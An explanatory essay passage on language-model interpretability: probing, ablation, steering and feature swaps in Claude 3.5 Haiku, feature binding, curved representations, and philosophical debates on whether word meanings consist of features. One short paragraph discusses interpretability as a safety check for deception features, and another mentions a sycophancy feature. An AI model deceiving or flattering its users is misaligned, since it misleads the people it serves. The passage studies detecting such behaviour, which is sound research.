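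The method was tested on branches left out of training. For places, the training data covered Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and the test data covered Asia and Africa. For organisms, the directions identified the right parent in 75% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. Edits like the one that moved Paris to Germany succeeded in 65% of cases in Llama 3.2 3B but in only 12% in Qwen3 14B. For research topics, no model exceeded 19%.

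In Llama 3.1 8B, a map trained on one domain could often identify parents in another, but edits made with it succeeded much less often, and in some combinations almost never. The model therefore seems to use different directions for the animal and place hierarchies, although some of the cues for identifying parents transfer. Sakata and colleagues also found that the overall shape the directions formed was more similar between two hierarchies than between a hierarchy and random nouns. But they passed only the hierarchies' vectors through the learned maps, not those of the random nouns, which might account for some of the similarity.

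This method does not force the levels to agree. For "dolphin", the directions in Llama 3.1 8B correctly gave Cetacea, the group of whales and dolphins, at the first level and "fish" at the next. For the Chinese city of Leping, they gave India, followed by Eastern Asia. Each level has its own map, so these mistakes may come from the maps and not from the model, which had answered questions about these facts correctly. But the mistakes show that researchers can read both "cetacean" and "fish" from a model's activations without finding any sign that the first rules out the second.

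## Does a model use the features that researchers find?

Researchers could read both "cetacean" and "fish" from the Llama model's activations for a dolphin, but the model had answered the questions about dolphins correctly, and "fish" had no apparent effect on its answers. Any other feature that researchers find may also have no effect on what a model answers.

*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, gives the example of a model that answers "Ottawa" while its activations contain the concept of Canada. The model might compute the capital from that concept, or the concept might only appear on a "display board" without affecting the answer. If replacing Canada with Australia in the activations changes the answer to "Canberra", the concept can influence the computation.

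### Removing, adding and swapping

An intervention changes the strength of a feature while the model is processing a text. If a feature has direction **d** and strength z, setting its strength to α changes the activation **x** to

**x**′ = **x** + (α − z)**d**

Setting α to zero removes the feature, which researchers call ablation. Setting α above z adds more of the feature, which is the usual form of steering. A swap lowers one feature and raises another.

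Suppose "cat" and "furry" are both active at strength 1, and later layers use them to score "soft" as the next word. The table compares three ways the layers might do this.

| Score for "soft" | Both active | "Furry" removed | "Furry" added where neither was active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × cat | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| cat + furry | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 × the larger of the two | 2 | 2 | 2 |

*Illustrative only: invented scores. Added features have strength 1.*

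The furry feature tracks furriness equally well in all three cases, so a probe can't distinguish them. Removing the feature lowers the score only in the second case. In the third, the model can use the furry feature, but removing it has no effect because the cat feature serves as a backup. So if removing a feature changes nothing, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) found that features for names in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, contribute to its predictions without being necessary. When a name was the right answer, removing its feature lowered the log odds of that name by 0.67 on average. This roughly halved the odds, but they typically started at about 41 to 1. Removing the feature had almost no effect on other prompts. Even after the researchers removed fifteen such features at once, the model got 98% of prompts right. Other features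 may also represent the names, or the SAE may have captured only part of what the model uses.

Removing features also requires a control, because almost any change to a model's activations changes its output somewhat. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) compares three runs. In the first, an SAE reconstructs the activations with nothing removed, since its errors alone can affect the output. The second removes the features under study, and the third removes an equal number of random ones. If the features under study signal a grammatical error, removing them should change the model's output much more on ungrammatical sentences than on grammatical ones.

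Removing a semantic feature can change a token's score much more than a control does. In Liu and Deng's tests, the median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic features, depending on the layer, and 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. However, they tested each semantic feature on the text that activated it most, so its effect in ordinary text may be much smaller.

Adding a feature shows that later layers can respond to its direction, but not that they normally do. In the best-known example, from 2024, Anthropic researchers strengthened a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. The model then brought up the bridge in every answer, as the newsletter Understanding AI describes, and even identified itself as the bridge. Grindrod objects that such steering is somewhat artificial, because the feature has to be stronger than it usually gets to have a noticeable effect. Steering also often makes the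 model's output incoherent.

A swap is a stricter test because it has to produce a particular new answer. Random damage could easily stop a model from answering "Ottawa", but it is very unlikely to make it answer "Canberra".

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used swaps to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They first drew an *attribution graph*, a map of how features influence one another and the model's answer on a single prompt.

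To draw the graph, the researchers replaced Haiku's feed-forward networks with a cross-layer transcoder that has 30 million features. They fixed the attention weights at the values Haiku had computed for the prompt and added error terms for what the transcoder failed to reproduce. They then deleted the features with little influence on the answer and grouped similar ones by hand. The graph describes the replacement model rather than Haiku, so they tested it by intervening on features in Haiku.

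Haiku completes one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin" at 98% probability. In the graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, while features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. Together these lead to "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to "Austin", so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a memorised shortcut.

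The researchers first suppressed each group of features separately. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named other states' capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model continued with something other than a capital.

The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features found using a prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento" with a probability of 97%. With Georgia features from a prompt about Savannah, it answered "Atlanta" with a probability of 78%. The word "Dallas" was still in the prompt and its features were still active, but the shortcut from "Dallas" wasn't strong enough to keep the answer "Austin".

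Features for places other than US states also produced the matching capitals. British Columbia gave "Victoria" (92%), China gave "Beijing" (66%) and the Byzantine Empire gave "Constantinople" (93%). But the researchers had to add these features at eight times their normal strength, compared with twice for California and Georgia. The researchers suggest that these features fit less naturally into a computation about states.

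Grindrod's objection to steering also applies here. The researchers pushed the Texas features to minus two times their original strength, although such features are never negative in normal processing. The swaps are therefore poor evidence of how much the Texas features normally contribute, but much better evidence of *what* they contribute, because each of the five replacements produced the correct capital.

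### The opposite of "small"

In a second experiment, Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese, followed by an open quotation mark. The graphs for all three were similar. Features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness, while separate features tracked the language and helped select a word in that language.

Of the 27 features in the shared parts of the graphs, 20 were active in all three languages. Only 10 had enough influence to remain in all three graphs after the researchers deleted the weaker ones, so the features' influence varied between prompts.

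The researchers then swapped the operation (finding an opposite), the word and the language separately.

| Features swapped | English prompt | French prompt | Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | large | grand | Chinese for "big" |
| opposite → synonym | little | minuscule | Chinese for "tiny" |
| small → hot | cold | froid | Chinese for "cold" |
| language | Chinese for "big" | big | grand |

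*The language swaps were English to Chinese, French to English, and Chinese to French.*

For the first swap, the researchers took synonym features from the English prompt "A synonym of 'small' is" and added them at the final token in the middle layers. The same features worked in all three languages. The researchers added them at six times their strength in the original prompt, though about four times was enough to change the answer in each language.

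The word swap took place earlier, at the token for "small". Many features at that token seemed to respond only to the word itself, but the researchers chose a group related to size because it influenced the answer most. They replaced it with heat-related features from an English prompt about "hot". This swap is the most relevant to a theory of word meaning, and it also amplified the new features the least, to 1.5 times their normal strength.

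In the first few layers, the language swap changed features that indicate the language of the quotation mark and of the document. The answer still meant "big" but was in the new language.

These results are strong evidence for features that carry meaning across languages. If Haiku had separate French features for "hot", adding the English ones to the French prompt should have done little, or perhaps produced the English word "cold". Instead, it produced "froid". The language features determined the language of the answer, and the heat features determined its meaning. The researchers also labelled and grouped the features before measuring their effects, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results.

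However, the features for largeness promote the English words "large" and "big" more directly than their equivalents in other languages, which makes English something like a default. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) also reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model.

Later evidence on switching languages is mixed. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) changed the output language with a small set of features. In *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), switches involving English failed with as many as 100 SAE features, in dictionaries of two sizes and at two strengths. A few features did account for the difference between closely related languages, such as Ukrainian and Russian. A model's default language may depend on too many features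 for a small edit to change it.

Haiku also separates a word's meaning from its sound. In the "grab it" couplet, it normally completes the second line, "His hunger was like a starving", with "rabbit" (81%) or "habit" (19%). When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features for rhyming with "it" at the end of the first line, the most likely words became "jaguar" (35%) and "cobra" (21%), which don't rhyme but still compare the hunger to an animal's. They also added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with that word in 70% of cases.

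### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The published cases are successes, and even in these, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model computes. According to Anthropic, understanding the graph for a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort.

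Each error term in the graph represents part of the computation that the transcoder could not reproduce, and nobody can interpret it. The method also takes the attention weights as given, without explaining them. In the French version of the antonym prompt, the features for opposites seem to produce "large" mainly by changing where the model attends. The graph can't show how this works, so the step from "small" to "large" is missing from the best example of the method.

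Interventions can't always fill these gaps. Lindsey and colleagues hold the changed features at fixed values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that effects before that layer agree with the direct effects in the graph. They give the most weight to changes in the final answer because this agreement isn't guaranteed there.

### Steering compared with simply asking

*AxBench* (2025) tested how well SAE features steer a model towards a concept, compared with simpler methods. An AI judge gives each response 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

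score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, but a zero in any category makes the overall score zero. A model that talks only about the Golden Gate Bridge would therefore score zero on any instruction it ignored, however fluent its answer. SAE features did worse than a set of simple baselines, and prompting the model to include the concept worked best.

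Jørgensen and Hansen argue in *Steering LLMs?* (2026) that this result was partly due to the choice of features. They labelled the features of Gemma 2 9B using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They gave a feature a tag if it was active much more often in posts with that tag than in other posts, and kept only the best matches. They also chose a separate strength for each feature, whereas *AxBench* had used one strength for all.

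With these changes, SAE steering did about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights, but still worse than prompting. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, so some of SAE steering's improvement may come from easier concepts. When Jørgensen and Hansen looked only at whether the concept appeared, most of the gap between SAE steering and prompting disappeared.

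Their selection normally included a measure of each feature's effect on the output, but leaving it out made little difference. Knowing when a well-chosen feature is active was therefore enough to predict what it does when strengthened. This result matters more for a theory of meaning than the ranking does, since a prompt can beat a feature simply because developers train models to follow instructions, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as a kind of controlled damage.

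Another way to choose features is to look at the model's weights. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether that feature will steer behaviour.

### Swapping concepts in newer studies

The Dallas and "small" experiments use hand-picked cases, and the researchers strengthened the new features where a swap needed it. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a more systematic test, with 1,200 pairs of prompts and a swap in each direction. The prompts in each pair ask for the same relation but involve different intermediate concepts, as the prompts about Dallas and Oakland do. In this test, the researchers took the strength of the new concept from the unedited partner prompt, so they could not keep increasing it until the answer changed.

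The test also compares a full swap with edits that only add the new concept or only remove the old one. If the answer that fits the new concept appears only after a full swap, the old concept was still supporting the original answer. A failed swap is harder to interpret, because the model may have reached the answer another way, or the researchers' direction may have captured only part of the concept.

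*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) swapped SAE features representing first names, and others representing animals, at every occurrence of the word. Removing the original concept worked almost perfectly at a high enough strength. Inserting a new one was harder, especially in models whose features were further from orthogonal, and interference between features is a natural explanation. In one successful case, adding an "aqua" feature turned a character called Mike into Aquaman and left the surrounding text unchanged.

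Some features have similar effects in different models. *SharedSAE* (2026) trained one dictionary of features for several models at once. A feature for rock layers promoted "sedimentary" and "stratigraphic" in Google's Gemma 3 and their Chinese equivalents in Alibaba's Qwen3. But features for fragments of words promoted incoherent sets of tokens in every model, so a feature can be shared without being meaningful.

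### Internal states as a safety check

These results make positive findings more useful than negative ones for safety. If a feature for deception is active and removing it changes the answer in the expected way, that is good evidence of a problem. Finding no such feature is only slightly reassuring, because Lindsey and colleagues think there is a very significant chance that researchers missed the relevant computation. A feature that reliably accompanies a behaviour can also serve as a warning signal, even if it doesn't affect the output. But GPT-2 still answered correctly after researchers removed fifteen name features, which suggests that removing such a feature may not stop the behaviour.

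## What can a set of features not express?

"A black cat chased a white dog" and "A white cat chased a black dog" activate the same features: black, white, cat, dog and chase. A bare set of active features doesn't record which ones belong together, so the two events get the same set. This is the binding problem. Recording how strongly each feature is active doesn't solve it, because the strengths are also the same for both sentences. Adding up feature directions, as in the linear representation hypothesis, doesn't solve it either, because a sum is the same in any order.

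Giving every combination its own feature, such as "black cat" and "white dog", would separate the two sentences. But this takes far more features, as with Olah's coloured shapes, and "black cat" would have nothing in common with "black dog".

### A separate pattern for each role

In his 1986 paper on family trees, Hinton wrote that feature theories deal mainly with similarity and offer no obvious way to represent several concepts that play different roles in one structure. To address this, he gave each role its own group of units, such as one for the agent (who acts) and one for the patient (who is acted on). Each unit stands for a role combined with a feature, such as "the agent is male".

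With such units, the first sentence about the cat activates agent-cat, agent-black, patient-dog and patient-white. In the second, agent-white and patient-black replace agent-black and patient-white. The result is still a set of active features, but each feature now includes a role.

John therefore has one pattern in "John hit Mary" and a different one in "Mary divorced John". The first of two objections Hinton considered is that storing John twice looks wasteful. He replied that a network often has to recall a whole fact from part of it. If the clue is that John was the agent, separate signals for "John" and "agent" would also match every fact in which John was the patient, so the network needs a pattern for the combination anyway. Similarly, anyone filling the gap in "c-ip" needs to know that the c comes first, not just that the word contains a c.

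The second objection is that nothing connects the pattern for John in one role to the pattern for John in another. Hinton's answer was to use a single standard pattern for John and a mechanism that translates between it and the patterns for each role.

### Multiplying a word by its role

In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) gave a general method for building such combinations. The work began as a response to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who had argued that neural networks can't properly represent structured thoughts. The method uses one vector for the *filler* (the content) and one for the *role*, and binds them by multiplying every number in the first by every number in the second. The result is their tensor product, written **f** ⊗ **r**. A whole structure is represented by the sum of these bindings.

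Take these invented vectors:

- black (1, 0) and white (0, 1)
- chaser (1, 1) and chased (1, −1)

Then black ⊗ chaser is (1×1, 1×1, 0×1, 0×1), or (1, 1, 0, 0), and white ⊗ chased is (0, 0, 1, −1). The colours in the two sentences add up to

- black chaser, white chased: (1, 1, 1, −1)
- white chaser, black chased: (1, −1, 1, 1)

Without the roles, both would be black + white = (1, 1). (The animals add the same amount to both sentences, so the example leaves them out.)

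To find the chaser's colour, the network needs a reading direction that has a product of 1 with the chaser vector and 0 with the chased vector, which here is (0.5, 0.5). Applying it to each half of (1, 1, 1, −1) gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which is (1, 0), or black. Applying it to the second sentence gives (0, 1), or white. This method is exact for any number of roles as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

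If the role vectors were (1, 0) and (0, 1), each role would have its own group of units to hold its filler's whole pattern, as in Hinton's scheme. Smolensky showed that nearly all earlier proposals for structured data in neural networks were special cases of this kind.

Multiplying a word's vector (the filler) by a vector for its role produces a much larger vector. If the filler has n numbers and the role has m, the product has n × m, so 1,000-dimensional words and 10-dimensional roles need 10,000 dimensions. Placing one structure inside another, as in "the dog that the cat chased slept", can mean multiplying by a second 10-dimensional role vector, which would bring the total to 100,000.

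The choice of roles also matters. Suppose the only roles are "adjective" and "noun", and a network adds up the bindings for "black cat" and "white dog". The total is the same as for "white cat" and "black dog", whatever vectors the network uses, so it still doesn't show which animal is black. Smolensky made this point with the strings *ax*, *bx*, *ay* and *by*.

### Fillers and roles in language models

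Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested whether trained networks contain anything like this. They started with small networks trained to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. For each network, they learned filler vectors for the numbers, role vectors for the positions, and a table of weights that maps the tensor products of these vectors to the network's activation. When they replaced the activation with this reconstruction, the network still produced the correct output 99.97% of the time.

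They then used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. They tested three language models (Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B) and three models that turn a sentence into one vector for uses such as search. For the language models, they used the activation at the full stop, where earlier work had found a summary of the sentence. The filler-role formula accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the sentence vectors and more than 60% in the language models' activations.

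Zhang and McCoy used the same formula to build sparse autoencoders (SAEs) without further training, with one feature for each pair such as "actor as subject". These accounted for 92% to 99% of the variation in the activations, compared with 97% to 99% for ordinary top-k SAEs. The researchers also measured how often a feature is more active on a sentence that contains its pair than on one that doesn't. The constructed features scored 95% to 100% and the ordinary ones 73% to 98%. But the researchers had specified the pairs when building the constructed SAEs, and SAEs trained with the same information scored 97% to 100%.

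Much of this evidence would look the same if "actor as subject" and "actor as object" were two unrelated features. In a tensor product, however, both use the same vector for "actor". The most relevant test is therefore whether the formula still works for word-role pairs that were left out of the training data. Zhang and McCoy left out some pairs and found that it did, though they describe this test as exploratory.

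In these sentences, the subject is always the second word, so the role could be a position instead of a grammatical function. There are also only 159 pairs (77 + 77 + 5), which fit easily into language models with thousands of dimensions. The experiment therefore can't show how a model would fit the roles of a full vocabulary into its dimensions.

### Days of the week on a circle

A set also assumes that each feature is something a unit or direction can represent alone, by being more or less active. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found an apparent exception. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, a small open model, the vectors for the days of the week lie in order around a circle. If Monday is day 0, day k is roughly at

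(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

Tuesday is then at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). The first number alone can't distinguish them, so a model needs both.

Any two features make a two-dimensional space, so Engels and colleagues needed a test for when two dimensions form one feature. They count a feature as reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude roughly do, or into parts that are never active together, as with breeds of dog. Otherwise it is irreducible. Real features are irreducible only to a degree. By this measure, the circles for days, months and years in GPT-2 ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 candidate groups of SAE features. The researchers found few other groups they could interpret and weren't sure why.

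The circle also affects answers. Given prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral got 31 of 49 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. The researchers moved the activation at the day's token to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only 8 right, so having the circle is not enough for a model to answer these prompts reliably.

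### Seven spokes

If the circle were a continuous scale, a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday should have a meaning, perhaps "late on Monday" or uncertainty about the day. Engels and colleagues found a hint of this when "very late on Monday" moved the vector slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim looked for such meanings in Llama 3.1 8B and found none (*Spokes, not a Ring*, 2026).

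Clock times shifted a day's vector by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" shifted the vector about as much. Moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move along a separate time-of-day direction changed the prediction by one to two hours.

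Uncertainty about the day didn't move the vector to a point between days on the circle either. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the vector stayed near the line from the centre to one of the two days and became shorter. When the sentence gave both days equal weight, the vector was 21% to 27% shorter than when the sentence was certain. When the researchers moved the vector around the circle at a steady speed in an early layer, the model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between.

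These results make the days easier to reconcile with the theory of active features. Each day behaves like a feature that can be stronger or weaker, and the circle adds information about which days are neighbours. Even the model's arithmetic may not depend on the circle. Gupta and colleagues cite 2026 work by Sheridan Feucht and others in which Llama handles cyclic concepts with ordinary base-10 addition. This could be compatible with the interventions on the circle, which show that the circle carries *which* day the prompt mentions but not that the model adds days by moving around it.

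There are only seven days of the week, so they are a poor test of whether models represent continuous quantities continuously. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous quantities such as colour to future work.

### Curves for quantities

A count of characters is closer to a continuous quantity. In text with a fixed line width, a model has to work out when the next word won't fit. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model represents the number of characters so far in the line, from 1 to 150, along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variation between the average vectors for each count. Changing the activation within those six dimensions alone changed where the model broke the line.

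A simple linear probe predicts the count very well (R² = 0.985), although the model doesn't store it along a straight line. A successful probe is therefore poor evidence that a property has a single direction.

The curve makes it easier to compare two quantities. Attention compares vectors by their dot product. If the count and the line width were single numbers, the dot product would multiply them, and the result would keep growing with the count rather than peak where the two match. If they were points on a circle of radius 1, at angles a and b, the dot product would be cos(a − b), which is largest when the angles are equal. Haiku does something similar with more complicated curves. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the count to line up with the curve for the line width, with a small offset, so they respond when the line is nearly full.

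*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) finds curved shapes for age, temperature, years and colour in Llama 3.1 8B. "Manifold" is the mathematical term for smooth curves and surfaces, used a bit loosely here. The colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface, and hue changes around the bowl.

### How an SAE cuts up a curve

An SAE has only straight directions with which to rebuild a curve. A circle shows what happens. Four directions at right angles, like the points of a compass, can rebuild every point on it. The point halfway between north and east needs both at strength 0.71, a total of 1.41. If there is also a north-east direction, that one feature at strength 1 is enough, and the sparsity penalty falls. In general, with n evenly spaced directions, the worst-placed point needs a total strength of

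1 / cos(180°/n)

To reconstruct a point on a unit circle midway between two neighbouring feature directions, the two features' activations must sum to 1.41 if there are four evenly spaced directions, 1.08 if there are eight and 1.01 if there are 24. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained sparse autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 features on a circle and saw a matching pattern, in which each feature covered an arc and more features gave a slightly lower loss.

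In Haiku, ten overlapping features cover the character count. One responds to roughly 35 to 55 characters and another to 45 to 65. For most counts, two features are active, and their strengths together locate the point on the curve quite accurately. But the list of features doesn't show that these two are neighbours, and the boundaries between them depend on the SAE as much as on the model.

Real SAEs are often less tidy. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types on Llama and found that all of them spread each curve over many more features than it has dimensions, with a lot of redundancy. For years, some features respond to the last digit, so they activate every ten years, while others carry information about the decade. It would be hard to guess from one of these features alone that it was part of a timeline.

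This may explain some problems with SAEs. Two training runs can divide the same curve at different points, which would make their features look inconsistent even though both describe the curve correctly. Strengthening a single feature can also push an activation off the curve, where there is no reason to expect the model to behave sensibly. Bhalla and colleagues recommend grouping features by whether they tend to activate together or exclude one another. This method recovered temperature and colour, and also found a scale of measurement uncertainty in scientific text that they hadn't been looking for. Grouping features with similar directions, as Engels and colleagues had done, worked less well.

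An SAE could also use up its dictionary by splitting common curves into many features. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a single very common curve took up so many features that an SAE with 100 million of them found only 3 million distinct things. They don't know whether this happens in practice. When the points in their toy data also varied in distance from the centre, extra features soon stopped improving the SAEs. The vectors for days vary in this way, which is mildly reassuring.

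### One vector for each token

The binding problem is less severe in a transformer than in a single set of features, because a transformer keeps a separate vector for every token. In "A black cat chased a white dog", attention can copy "black" into the vector at "cat" and "white" into the vector at "dog". The model then has two sets, {cat, black} and {dog, white}, which record which animal has which colour without a tensor product.

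Some evidence suggests that models leave information in separate places until a computation uses it. Haiku keeps the line width at the token for the line break and the character count at the current token, and attention brings them together. That task involves counting, but an experiment by Zhang and McCoy involves grammar and is closer to the example of the cat and the dog. Their prompt was "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which a model should complete with "actor". They replaced activations with those from the same prompt with "linguist" in place of "actor". In early layers, the answer changed when they did this at the word "actor", and in late layers, it changed when they did this at the last token.

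Giving each token its own vector doesn't remove the problem. In a left-to-right model, the vector at "cat" is the same in "the black cat chased the dog" and "the black cat was chased by the dog", because the sentences differ only after that word. The model has to represent who chased whom at a later token, where one vector must combine an animal with its role. Models seem to do this, since the activations at the full stop contain the subject, verb and object together. So the claim that meaning is a set of active features is much more plausible for words than for sentences.

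Even for a single word, a set of features may not show who does what to whom. Cats chase mice, and dogs chase cats. If the features of "cat" included chase, mouse and dog, the same set would also fit an animal that chases dogs and runs from mice. A feature such as "chases mice" would avoid this, but it already combines an action with its object, as a sentence does. In Hinton's account, a model could instead store such facts outside the set, in the learned interactions between the features of different words.

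## Can the meaning of a word consist of features?

"Chases mice" can be part of the meaning of "cat" only if meanings have parts. Jerrold Katz and Jerry Fodor proposed in 1963 that the meaning of a word breaks down into simpler meanings that other words share. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) gives Katz's later example of "dog", whose meaning divides into animate, mammal and canine.

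In the strictest form of this view, a word's features form a definition, so the word applies to everything that has all of them and to nothing else. An entry in *The Encyclopedia of the Mind* suggests defining a lemon as a pale yellow, tart, oval citrus fruit, but this excludes unripe lemons, which are green. "Adult unmarried male" works better for "bachelor", though according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), philosophers have found few successful definitions.

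### Fodor changes his mind

Fodor later rejected the theory and argued against it for much of his career. One reason was the shortage of definitions. Another was that children don't seem to learn simple meanings first and then combine them into complex ones.

He also relied on an argument by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine that nobody can separate truths of meaning from truths of fact without circular reasoning. "Cats are animals" looks like part of what "cat" means, while "many cats live in flats" looks like a fact about cats. But saying that the first is true purely because of the meaning of "cat" assumes we already know what belongs to that meaning. Without an independent test, a theorist can't say which features are part of the meaning and which are just beliefs about cats.

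The *residuum problem* is about what remains of a word's meaning when one part is removed. Removing "unmarried" from the definition of "bachelor" leaves "adult male", which is itself a meaning. Everything red is coloured, so "colour" ought to be part of the meaning of "red", but the rest would then have to pick out red things without implying that they have a colour, and no possible meaning does that. If the rest does imply colour, it already means "red", and the "colour" part is redundant. Katz's analysis of "dog" has the same problem, since anything canine is already a mammal.

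Fodor concluded that most word meanings have no parts. In his view, "cat" means what it does because the concept is connected to cats, whatever a person believes about them.

### What graded features change

A feature in a language model can have any strength, whereas Katz and Fodor's parts were either present or absent. Grindrod argues that this difference answers some of Fodor's objections. Definitions may have failed because they treated matters of degree as yes-or-no questions. An unripe lemon can score low on "yellow" and high on the other features of a lemon. Features learned from huge amounts of real text are also a new kind of evidence, which could partly make up for the lack of support from studies of children.

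As for Quine, Grindrod follows Noam Chomsky in suggesting that research might still discover a line between meaning and fact, though it has not done so yet. A model learns whatever helps it predict text, and nothing in that task rewards it for keeping "cats are animals" apart from "many cats live in flats". Hinton's theory doesn't need this line, since it counts even the association between cats and women as part of the meaning, but this makes it harder to say when two people mean the same thing.

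Grindrod thinks that graded features make the residuum problem worse, because it is unclear what it would mean to halve the strength of a "royal" feature in "king". A weaker feature might represent uncertainty about a property rather than half of the property, as the shorter vectors for an uncertain day of the week seem to do. A weaker "royal" feature might similarly represent the possibility that a king is an impostor.

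The geometry of hierarchies suggests an answer to the original problem. Park and colleagues treat a narrow concept as a broader one plus a refinement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "colour" is (1, 0) and the refinement for red is (0, 1), while the word vectors are (1, 1) for "red", (1, −1) for "green" and (0, 0) for "table". The refinement has a product of 1 with "red", −1 with "green" and 0 with "table". It distinguishes red from green but is not the meaning of any word. Fodor assumed that whatever is left of a meaning after the broader concept is removed must itself be a possible meaning. Someone who treats features as directions can reject that assumption, but the refinement is then not a simpler meaning, which means giving up part of what Katz and Fodor originally claimed.

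Fodor's argument against theories based on typical features also applies to graded features. A goldfish is not a typical pet or a typical fish, but it is a typical pet fish. Someone could therefore know what is typical of pets and of fish without being able to work out what is typical of pet fish. "Not a cat" is even harder to explain this way, because it applies to bagels and to Tuesdays, which have no typical features in common.

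A transformer can do more than add up the features of "pet" and "fish". Just as a unit that responds to "toy" and "animal" together can add the feature "soft" to a toy lion, another unit could add "small" and "orange" to a pet fish. Fodor's reply to similar proposals was that the extra information comes from the world, not from the meanings of the two words. His reply is convincing only if meaning can be separated from knowledge of the world, which Hinton's theory doesn't require. "Not a cat" remains a problem, because understanding it seems to require a logical operation rather than a list of features.

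### Parts of an activation and parts of a meaning

Grindrod argues that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do not get around these arguments. Even if an SAE can rebuild the activation at "cat" by adding up features, it does not follow that those features are parts of the word's meaning. Suppose every English word is printed on its own sheet of paper, and each sheet is cut into ten equal columns. Many columns will be identical, so many words can be rebuilt from a common stock of them. Words that share a column are alike because of the font and layout, not because of their meaning.

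The analogy shows that successful reconstruction is not enough. Bricken and colleagues found the same in practice when their SAE extracted features from a transformer whose weights they had shuffled. But printed columns and features behave differently when swapped. Replacing the column for "t" with one for "r" turns "cat" into "car" and "bat" into "bar", two unrelated changes of meaning. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced features for smallness with features for heat, the model's answer changed to "cold" in English, French and Chinese. Such consistent effects, which swapping printed columns cannot produce, are evidence that some features carry meaning.

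Grindrod also argues that SAE features don't look like basic meanings. Many track grammar or word endings, and one in Claude tracks the model's own sycophancy. Others are far too specific, such as those for video compression standards or the staining of tissue samples, and larger dictionaries tend to make this problem worse.

This is a good reason to doubt that the features in current SAEs are the parts of word meanings, but a weaker reason to doubt that models have such parts at all. An SAE can miss a general feature that the activation contains, and Park and colleagues estimated a direction for "animal" without using an SAE. Hinton's family-tree network learned general features when it had only six units for people. An SAE with millions of features doesn't have that constraint, so how specific its features are may depend more on its own size than on the model's.

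### Relations instead of parts

Grindrod concludes that meaning in language models is still *holistic*, in that words get their meanings from their relations to other words, most importantly similarity. On this view, the features are additional items in the same network, linked to words and to one another by similarity, rather than building blocks of word meanings.

Grindrod sees one difficulty with this. Between any two directions there is a third, so if every direction were a feature, there would be infinitely many features, and they could not form a network of separate points. Grindrod answers that we shouldn't expect to find a meaning halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning". The days of the week support this answer, but Haiku's curve for counting characters fits it less well.

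A network of similarities also leaves out things that features can represent. Similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't show that "animal" is broader than "cat". "Hot" may be close to both "warm" and "cold", and the strength of the links doesn't show which is its opposite.

The features of all words determine how similar the words are, but the features can't be recovered from the similarities alone, because rotating all the vectors together changes the features without changing the similarities. If a model uses some directions separately, as the swaps suggest, a description based only on similarity omits those directions.

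So there could be more to meaning than similarity, even if SAE features are not basic meanings. Grindrod accepts that meanings could be both composed of features and holistic if words were related through the features they share, much as in Hinton's theory.

### Do two people mean the same by "cat"?

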